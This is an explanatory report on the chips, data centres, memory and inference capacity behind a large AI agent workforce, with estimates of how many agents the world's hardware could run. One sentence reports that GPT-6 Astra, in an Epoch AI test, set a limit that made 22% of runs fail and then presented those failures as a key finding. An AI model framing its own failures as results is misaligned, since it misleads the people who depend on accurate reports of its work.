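# The Compute and Data Centres Needed for a Large AI Workforce: Scale, Location and Governance

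## What is an AI workforce, and what does it run on?

An AI workforce is all the AI agents doing work that people would otherwise be paid to do. An AI agent is one running session of an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a customer database. The same model can run in many sessions at once, so a company with one good model can run anywhere from a handful of agents to a few million, depending on how much hardware is available. Each session uses part of the capacity of AI chips, which sit in data centres that need electricity, cooling, land and a building permit. This resource is called compute, which can mean either the computing power of the chips or the amount of calculation they perform.

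### Why the number of chips matters

Much of the interest in AI workforces comes from an argument about economic growth. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that if AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they do today. Its reasoning is roughly that the supply of labour limits how fast an economy can grow, and that the number of AI chips can double in a year while the human population cannot. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised its spending on compute from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025.

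Most of this depends on agents doing the job "fully". Suppose a job takes ten hours and agents can do eight of them at no cost. A person still has to work the other two, so each person's output rises at most fivefold. After that, buying more chips adds nothing until agents can do the remaining tasks or somebody reorganises the job to remove those tasks.

Epoch AI also suggests a narrower route to fast growth. By its rough count, the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total. An AI workforce far too small to have much effect on the world economy could still be many times larger than that, and if it worked mainly on AI research, it might speed up the development of its successors.

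The idea is popularly known as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person working at a computer can do, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The hardware used to train it can then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a later essay, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January 2026, he imagined the country with 50 million inhabitants and warned that it might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

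Even Amodei does not expect such a country to transform everything at once. Extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks extra intelligence will face similar limits: cells grow at a fixed speed, some questions lack data, and clinical trials have legal requirements. He guesses that these limits will be severe at first and ease as the AI finds ways around them. This is a weaker claim than saying that output simply follows the number of chips, and it seems more defensible.

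Because an AI workforce depends on large, expensive equipment, governments can find and regulate it. Compute governance means steering AI through rules on chips, data centres and access to them.

### What present agents can and cannot do

Current AI agents can do some of the tasks in many jobs but fail at others, so people who estimate the size of an AI workforce usually count in human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time person, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could run millions of human-equivalent workers, but noted that this does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of millions of employees.

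The Remote Labor Index is one broad measure of the share of tasks that AI can do. It is a test made by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the test uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered.

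When the test came out, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's November comparison, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

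The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a professional does quickly.

A freelance commission also comes with a written brief and the necessary files, and ends with one delivery. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. Work inside an organisation is messier. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that Epoch AI's own staff do, including graphic design and research planning, and marked the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. The two best models met 65% of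 the requirements on average, but a human who handed in the same work would have had every task rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding. Fable 5.1, however, had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard for an employee.

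In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, but noted that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

### One task, from the request to the chips and back

Suppose a sales manager in New York asks an agent to find the customers whose contracts expire next month, correct their records and draft a reminder to each. This is ordinary work for current systems. OpenAI lists online forms, customer records and web research among the uses of GPT-6 Astra.

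The request travels over the internet to a data centre, perhaps in Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the travel time as about 12.5 milliseconds. At the data centre, software splits the request into tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and passes them to the model.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, together with the rules for combining them with incoming tokens. Its developer sets the parameters in training, by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. Training Grok 4, a leading model from the company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which Epoch AI calculates would have taken a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. A developer pays for training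 once per model but pays for inference each time anyone uses it, so an AI workforce mainly needs compute for inference. Training and inference compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference and the rest to training and experiments.

During inference on the sales manager's request, the chips combine the incoming tokens with the parameters to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the chips repeat the calculation for the next token. According to Epoch AI, a leading model typically produces about 100 words per second, so a 1,000-word reply takes around ten seconds.

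A chatbot would stop there, but in an agent's session some of the tokens form a command, such as a search of the customer database for contracts that end in January. An ordinary program, usually on an ordinary computer, carries out the command and returns the result as text or a picture of the screen. The result becomes more tokens, and the model continues from the longer text to its next command. This loop repeats until the records are correct and the reminders are ready, which can take a while, and the manager receives an answer only at the end. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra spent roughly 40 minutes on each task and scored 72.6%, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

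Companies charge for all this by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $40 per million output tokens, which it writes. If the sales manager's agent read 500,000 tokens and wrote 50,000, the bill would be $6.

The calculation happens on AI chips, which perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the best-known maker. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token. Each of those parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token in total.

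A processor has room for only a tiny part of a model, so the chips have to fetch the parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor. If each parameter takes up one byte, GPT-5's chips would have to fetch 50 to 300 gigabytes from HBM for each token they add to an agent's text. HBM also holds the KV cache, a record of what the agent has read and written so far. Without it, the chips would have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows during the task, so an agent 40 minutes into a job uses more memory than one that has just started.

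### The parts of a data centre

One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A leading model needs more than that, so several chips must each hold part of it and exchange results for every token. Manufacturers therefore put the chips close together in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs of a later generation. According to Epoch AI, its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kilowatts.

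A data centre is a building full of such racks, and a campus is a group of these buildings on one site with a shared power supply. Cables and switches link the racks to one another and to outside networks. Training depends most on the links between racks, because tens of thousands of chips may be working on a single calculation.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and at these densities fans and air conditioning cannot remove it fast enough. A liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and transfers the heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the room. Epoch AI describes two common ways to remove the heat from that water. A water-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a tower where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils, which lets the site reuse much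 more of its water.

Power from the public grid arrives at high voltage. A substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Some sites also have on-site generation, meaning power plants that supply the data centre directly. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Backup power, usually from diesel generators, takes over when the main supply fails. Epoch AI mentions plans for 238 diesel generators at one data centre for Anthropic.

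### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can do about a thousand trillion (10^15) per second on numbers stored in 16 bits, and about twice as many on numbers stored in 8. AI chips of different makes and ages vary widely in speed, so analysts convert their computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI puts the older A100 at about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the 25,000 A100s it thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4 come to roughly 7,500 H100-equivalents.

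The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it can mislead somewhat. It measures calculation speed and ignores memory, so two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to run quite different numbers of agents. It also uses the speed on the specification sheet. For its estimate of OpenAI's output, Epoch AI assumed that chips doing inference reach only about 5% to 30% of that speed. Compute capacity is the amount of AI computing that installed and powered chips can deliver, so it excludes chips that don't yet have power. It is harder to know than the number of chips a company has bought.

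Whole sites are usually measured by their power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. According to Epoch AI, Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1 GW on average.

A figure in gigawatts may refer to the chips, to all the computing equipment or to the entire site, and the differences are large. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. A standard server with eight of them also contains ordinary processors, network cards and fans, and can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts for each H100. The site draws still more because of cooling and losses in the transformers and wiring. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. If the ratio is 1.25, each H100 accounts for about 1.6 kilowatts of the site's supply. A 1 GW site would then have power for about 630,000 H100s, whereas dividing 1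 GW by 700 watts would give 1.4 million.

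## How does one rack of chips serve many agents?

The number of agents a stock of chips can run depends largely on how well the agents share the chips. A single rack can serve thousands of sessions at once if each has only a dozen or so pages of text in its context, which is the text the model takes into account when it writes. With a book-length context, the same rack may serve only a few hundred.

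### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

When a request arrives, the chips first process all of its input, a stage called prefill. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together. They fetch each part of the model from high-bandwidth memory once and use it for all of them, so fetching takes little time compared with the arithmetic. The chips' calculation speed therefore limits prefill.

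During prefill the chips also fill the KV cache. K and V stand for keys and values, two lists of numbers that each layer of the model calculates for each token. To take earlier text into account, the model uses an operation called attention, which compares the current token with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much each one's values contribute. The keys and values of old tokens don't change as the text grows, so the chips can store them for later use.

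The chips then generate the reply, in a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chips must produce them one at a time. For every token, they fetch the model's parameters and the session's whole KV cache from memory again, then do only a little arithmetic with that data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processors, therefore limits decode. With only one session on the rack, the processors would be idle most of the time.

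Batching uses most of that idle time. A chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to the next token of many sessions, so fetching the model takes about as long for five hundred sessions as for one. But each session has its own KV cache, so every session added to the batch adds data to fetch, and a session with a long context adds a lot more.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) quantifies this for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's parameters are public, so outsiders can calculate what it takes to run, which they can't do for the leading closed models. In May 2026 it was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, though it scored about the same as GPT-5 had the previous August.

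Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Different tokens use different parameters, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The 72 chips in the rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, can together perform 720,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory can transfer 576 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

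Each request in the example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, slightly more than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Calculation and data transfer can happen at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(calculation time, memory time)

Prefill takes two operations per active parameter for each token, so a request needs 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 510 trillion operations. The rack could do these in 0.7 milliseconds, and attention raises the time to about 1 millisecond. During decode, the rack fetches the model 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many sessions share it. The KV cache for 8,000 tokens is about 280 megabytes, and fetching it 1,000 times adds roughly half a millisecond per session. If B is the number of sessions in the batch, the times in milliseconds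 are as follows.

| Stage | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Total | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Prefill leaves the memory almost idle, and decode leaves the processors partly idle. Operators can therefore split the next batch's prefill into pieces and run them while the current batch decodes, a technique called chunked prefill. The full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals in the last row. For a batch of 869 sessions, overlapping the stages cuts the cycle from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

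The calculation and memory times are equal when 1.5 × B = 869 + 0.5 × B, which gives a batch of 869 sessions. Below that size, memory is the limit, and adding sessions raises the rack's output from about 109,000 tokens per second at a batch of 100 to about 667,000 at 869. Above it, calculation is the limit, and adding sessions leaves the rack's output unchanged while reducing each session's share. Each session receives about 770 tokens per second at a batch of 869 and about 330 at 2,000.

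Epoch AI's rounded figures don't quite agree with one another. It derives 0.3 × B milliseconds for the calculation in decode but uses 0.5 × B in the sum. With 0.3, the limit would change at a batch of about 1,090 rather than 870, and the rack's maximum would be about 770,000 tokens per second. Its full model, which treats attention more carefully and includes speculative decoding, gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. These differences don't matter much, because real racks fall well short of all four figures.

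Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the large model. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it processes input, and keeps those that match its own output. Each correct prediction saves one fetch of the large model and the cache. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size, but it does not speed up prefill, so the total gain is 1.6 to 2 times. It also makes the chips do more arithmetic per fetch, so calculation becomes the limit at a smaller batch size, beyond which speculative decoding no longer helps.

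### From the theoretical rack to a real one

These formulas assume that every chip runs at its rated speed and that messages between chips take no time. To correct for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the benchmark's first version ran continuous tests across hundreds of chips. Epoch AI fitted its model to the speeds measured in 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, the processors ran at 65% of their rated speed and the memory at 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The memory figure is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it includes the time chips spend passing data to one another.

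This correction lowers the rack's output from 640,000 to about 400,000 tokens per second and also changes the best batch size. In the simple formulas, slow memory hurts more than slow processors, so without speculative decoding, the point where calculation replaces memory as the limit rises from 870 sessions to several thousand. The figure of 870 helps explain the trade-off, but it is not a good guide to running a rack.

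Even the 400,000 figure is partly an extrapolation. Before the correction, the model overestimated benchmark speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less where throughput was high. The fastest Kimi runs in InferenceX also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Epoch AI assumes that 35 tokens per second is the slowest speed users will accept. At that speed, 400,000 tokens per second would support about 11,000 sessions generating text at once. Their KV caches would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits easily alongside the model.

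### How long contexts cut capacity

Epoch AI then applied the calculation to all the GB200 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and to the newer GB300s, which calculate 50% faster and have about 50% more memory but the same bandwidth. Both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million chips, enough for about 48,000 racks, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last two columns below divide Epoch AI's totals by the number of racks and then by 35 tokens per second.

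| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Per rack | Sessions per rack at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10,000 | 300 |

Capacity falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, though the input grows only 16-fold. Each new token has to be compared with all the tokens before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention. This is also why calculation becomes the limit at a much smaller batch when inputs are longer, such as a batch of 130 for inputs of 25,000 tokens.

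All three totals assume that every one of these chips runs inference all the time, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than half of its compute for inference. The totals also assume that the model doesn't change. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take nearly three times as much memory at the same precision. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts it in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5.

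The last row probably understates the output for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn, so the chips have to process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. An agent usually continues from text that the chips have already processed. If the cache is still in memory, the chips can skip most of that work and mainly have to fetch the cache, which at this length is about 4.5 gigabytes for every pass through the model. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a rack could do that nearly 40,000 times a second, which is almost four times the output in the last row, even without speculative decoding. This is an upper limit, because the chips also have to fetch the model and process any new text, but it suggests that much of the 40-fold fall comes from assuming that the chips must reprocess earlier text.

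### What agents do to the hardware

SemiAnalysis has since tried to measure agents directly with AgentX, a benchmark that replays 393 sessions its staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens but only 413 output tokens. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. The sessions come from one firm and consist of coding, so agents doing other work, such as customer service, may look quite different.

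Most of that input is old text. A coding agent reads a file, runs a test, reads the result and makes a change, and each step sends the whole history back to the model with a little added at the end. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a similar benchmark, whose sample of 500 coding sessions contains 18,997 prompts, or about 38 per session. If a context grew evenly to 100,000 tokens over 38 prompts, the chips would have to process nearly 2 million input tokens without a cache, but only 100,000 with a perfect cache, because they would process each token once.

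With a good cache, serving an agent takes far less compute than you would expect from its token count. Nvidia, citing OpenRouter's data, says a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, but many of these may come from the cache. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, more than 95% of the input tokens could come from the cache.

While an agent waits for a tool, its session writes nothing, but its cache still occupies memory that another session could use. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, tools take a median of about one second and at most five seconds to return a result. The operator can leave the cache where it is, move it to slower memory, or delete it and repeat the prefill when the agent resumes.

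Quilici and colleagues show how much this depends on memory size. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of Nvidia's chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more high-bandwidth memory. The B300 system had room for about 43 million tokens of KV cache and the B200 system for 22 million, presumably because the model takes up the same space on both and the cache gets what is left. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the input was already in the B300 system's fast memory. The B200 system had 73% there with only 196 sessions, and fetched nearly another 20% from the server's ordinary memory. On the older H200, relying on ordinary memory made responses unreasonably slow as the number of users grew.

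An agent's next request also has to reach the chips that hold its cache. In a test of another model, MiniMax M3, on GB200 chips, each group of chips kept its own part of the cache, and sessions often went to the wrong group. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have. When a session with 300,000 tokens of history reaches the wrong group, those chips have to process the whole history again. Agents that launch helpers also make the load come in bursts, because each helper starts with a fresh context and needs prefill immediately.

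Some operators handle bursts and long inputs by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so that neither has to wait for the other. Nvidia's most competitive configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX work this way. Chipmakers may take the idea further with more specialised chips for agents, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early sign of this.

### Ordinary processors and memory

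An agent's tools run on central processing units (CPUs), the processors found in any computer, not on AI chips. CPUs also direct requests to the right chips and manage how caches move between different kinds of memory. With too few CPUs, agents wait for their tools while expensive AI chips sit idle.

According to Quartz (2026), the chipmaker AMD says chatbots usually run on one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, and expects agents to move this ratio towards one to one. AMD sells CPUs, so it has an interest in this forecast. But TMTPost's *Agent改写算力账本，CPU不再是AI服务器的配角？* reports that the market research firm TrendForce also expects server CPU shipments to grow 31% in 2026 and links the growth to agents. One to one seems plausible for agents that spend much of their time compiling and testing code, but less plausible for agents that mostly read and write documents.

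Ordinary memory also matters, because it can hold the part of the KV cache that doesn't fit in high-bandwidth memory. Quilici and colleagues found that this works best when ordinary memory has 1.5 to 3 times as much space as the cache has in high-bandwidth memory. In the B300 test, that meant 3 terabytes of ordinary memory.

Artificial Analysis uses a more direct measure than H100-equivalents: the number of simultaneous agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting set response times. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a system of H200s, again with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That figure is the vendor's best case, and it compares new chips with a generation that runs such large models poorly.

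### How fast capacity is growing

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size and requests of fixed length. The total computing power of AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Epoch AI used the lower figure because the slower trend limits growth in the long run. It expected somewhat faster growth for long contexts while bandwidth remained the bottleneck, but found little difference when it modelled short and long requests separately.

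A newer estimate, also from Epoch AI, is higher. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power on 8-bit numbers had grown only 2.6-fold.

The gap arises mainly because the two estimates measure different things. Li's figure uses an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed. Memory and links have also improved in newer chips, which helps agents because they depend heavily on large caches. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's May model gave less weight to such gains because it assumed that chips process every long input from scratch, which makes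 calculation speed the limit.

The periods also differ, since 3.4 describes a trend over several years and 4.6 is the result for one. Raw computing power grew more slowly than usual that year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the average since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, well above that year's 2.6. Sales of new computing power surged in 2023 and have grown more slowly since, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 on You's estimate. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

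For agents over the past year, 4.6-fold is the better growth figure, since it comes from a measure designed for their kind of work. It is riskier to project forward, because a little over a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from chips that serve agents better for the same computing power. One year is little evidence that this improvement will continue at the same rate. After two years, growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies capacity by about 12, and 4.6-fold by about 21.

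## How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

Nearly every estimate of the number of AI workers comes from the same division:

number of workers = compute available to run agents ÷ compute that one worker needs

Analysts know fairly well how much compute is available, because chips are expensive and companies report much of what they spend on them. The compute that one AI worker needs is much harder to estimate. Analysts have based estimates on the computing power of a human brain, the speed at which people think, the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person an hour, and the memory that one running agent occupies. For the same set of chips, these methods can give numbers of workers that differ by a factor of hundreds.

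### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI allows a comparison of the first three methods. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Chips running models reach only a fraction of their rated speed, so Epoch AI estimated that these 480,000 performed about 10^25 operations a day.

The brain method treats one worker as one brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

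10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this figure of 116,000 workers to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own median of 7 million. That looks like a mistake, since 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. A fair comparison would make the gap smaller still, because the calculation counts 24 hours of brain time per worker, while Epoch AI's own methods assume an eight-hour day. At eight hours per worker, the same chips could run about 350,000 workers, and the median would be about 20 times that number.

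A brain-based figure doesn't depend on which model the chips run, so it is useful for forecasts about models that don't exist yet. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a figure ten times lower would give ten times as many workers. Carlsmith's figure is also hundreds of times higher than what a current model like GPT-5 needs to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which works out to about 1 trillion to 5 trillion operations per second at that speed.

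The next two methods need a count of the tokens OpenAI's models produce, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. Dividing 10^25 operations by GPT-5's operations per token gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT probably handled 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the models, which gives about 20 trillion tokens a day. Its median estimate was 19 trillion. This seems reasonable given that Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. Google's total, however, presumably includes text that the models only read.

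For human thinking speed, Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Sometimes it is worth more. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator would think, for example. On software tasks it seems to be worth a lot less. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person would think only about 30,000 tokens in that time. Eight hours of such tasks would therefore take GPT-5 between 0.8 million and 8 million tokens:

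19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers

This is probably the best of the three methods because it starts from finished work. But the tasks all involve software, and other kinds of work may need far more or far fewer tokens.

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range, so the median is only a rough guide.

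Agents have since made token counts harder to interpret. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, but were mostly rereading text they had already seen. The 38-prompt coding session described earlier used nearly 2 million input tokens, as many as a person thinks in eight working days, but the new text was equivalent to less than half a day's thinking.

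The same division gives a rough estimate for the whole world. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that global demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. If each worker produces 0.8 million to 8 million tokens per working day, that would be the output of 2 million to 430 million workers.

### Counting by memory

The fourth method avoids tokens and starts from memory. The model takes up a fixed amount, and the agents' KV caches have to fit into the rest:

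number of agents = (total memory − memory for the model) ÷ KV cache per agent

Dean (2025) estimated how many AI agents a very large, hypothetical inference chip could run. The estimate appears in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during that year. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and runs a model with 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 5 terabytes. Dean set aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, leaving 11 terabytes for caches. That is enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of context each, at about 25 gigabytes per agent. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 agents.

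The result depends heavily on how compactly a model stores its cache. Kimi K2.6, a smaller model, needs only about 0.7 gigabytes of cache for 20,000 tokens.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one runs, so a count means little without a speed. Dean's 440,000 agents would each write 45 tokens per second. The same thousand chips could instead run 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens per second. Each agent would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

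In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so they projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300 chips, or their equivalents, could be made with it. They then multiplied this by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. They counted each uninterrupted session as one agent and had in mind the models that power tools such as Claude Code.

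Their article summarises a longer Epoch AI report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, those chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models (the most capable ones), or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

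Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many agents a chip can serve. Each GB300 served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 1.4 for each H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li and Bye used a figure close to 57.5, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. On the same chips, the frontier range works out to only 1 to 5 agents per chip.

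So the choice of model changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58. The frontier range is also wide because the developers of leading models don't publish their models' sizes, and Epoch AI had to rely partly on the cost of an hour of agent time.

### From agents to working hours

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that runs continuously works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees.

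| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time employees with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate | 33 million | 139 million |
| Frontier, high estimate | 171 million | 718 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

Li and Bye round the frontier results to 140 million and 700 million. For comparison, the United States has 342 million people, of whom about 100 million are knowledge workers.

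The factor of 4.2 applies only if agents always have work to do. An agent that answers customers, or that needs a manager's approval before each step, may have little to do at night. If it were busy only during office hours, it would supply the hours of one employee, and the frontier range would return to 33 million to 171 million. Operators can fill some of the quiet hours with customers in other time zones or with jobs that aren't urgent, so the real factor is probably between 1 and 4.2.

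The count also assumes that every chip has a data centre to go into. Li and Bye note that slow construction could delay the hardware coming online, in which case the full number of agents would not be running until after 2027.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Several people made such estimates before agents could do much useful work, usually by assuming that the chips that trained a model would then run it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words per second, and expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI in 2025 is equivalent to about 16 million copies at that speed, more than five times his forecast for GPT-5.

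The main reason seems to be that models did not grow as Davidson assumed. In Davidson's calculation, GPT-5 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-4, so each copy would have needed much more compute to run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses only 50 billion to 300 billion parameters per token, fewer than the roughly 500 billion Davidson used for GPT-4.

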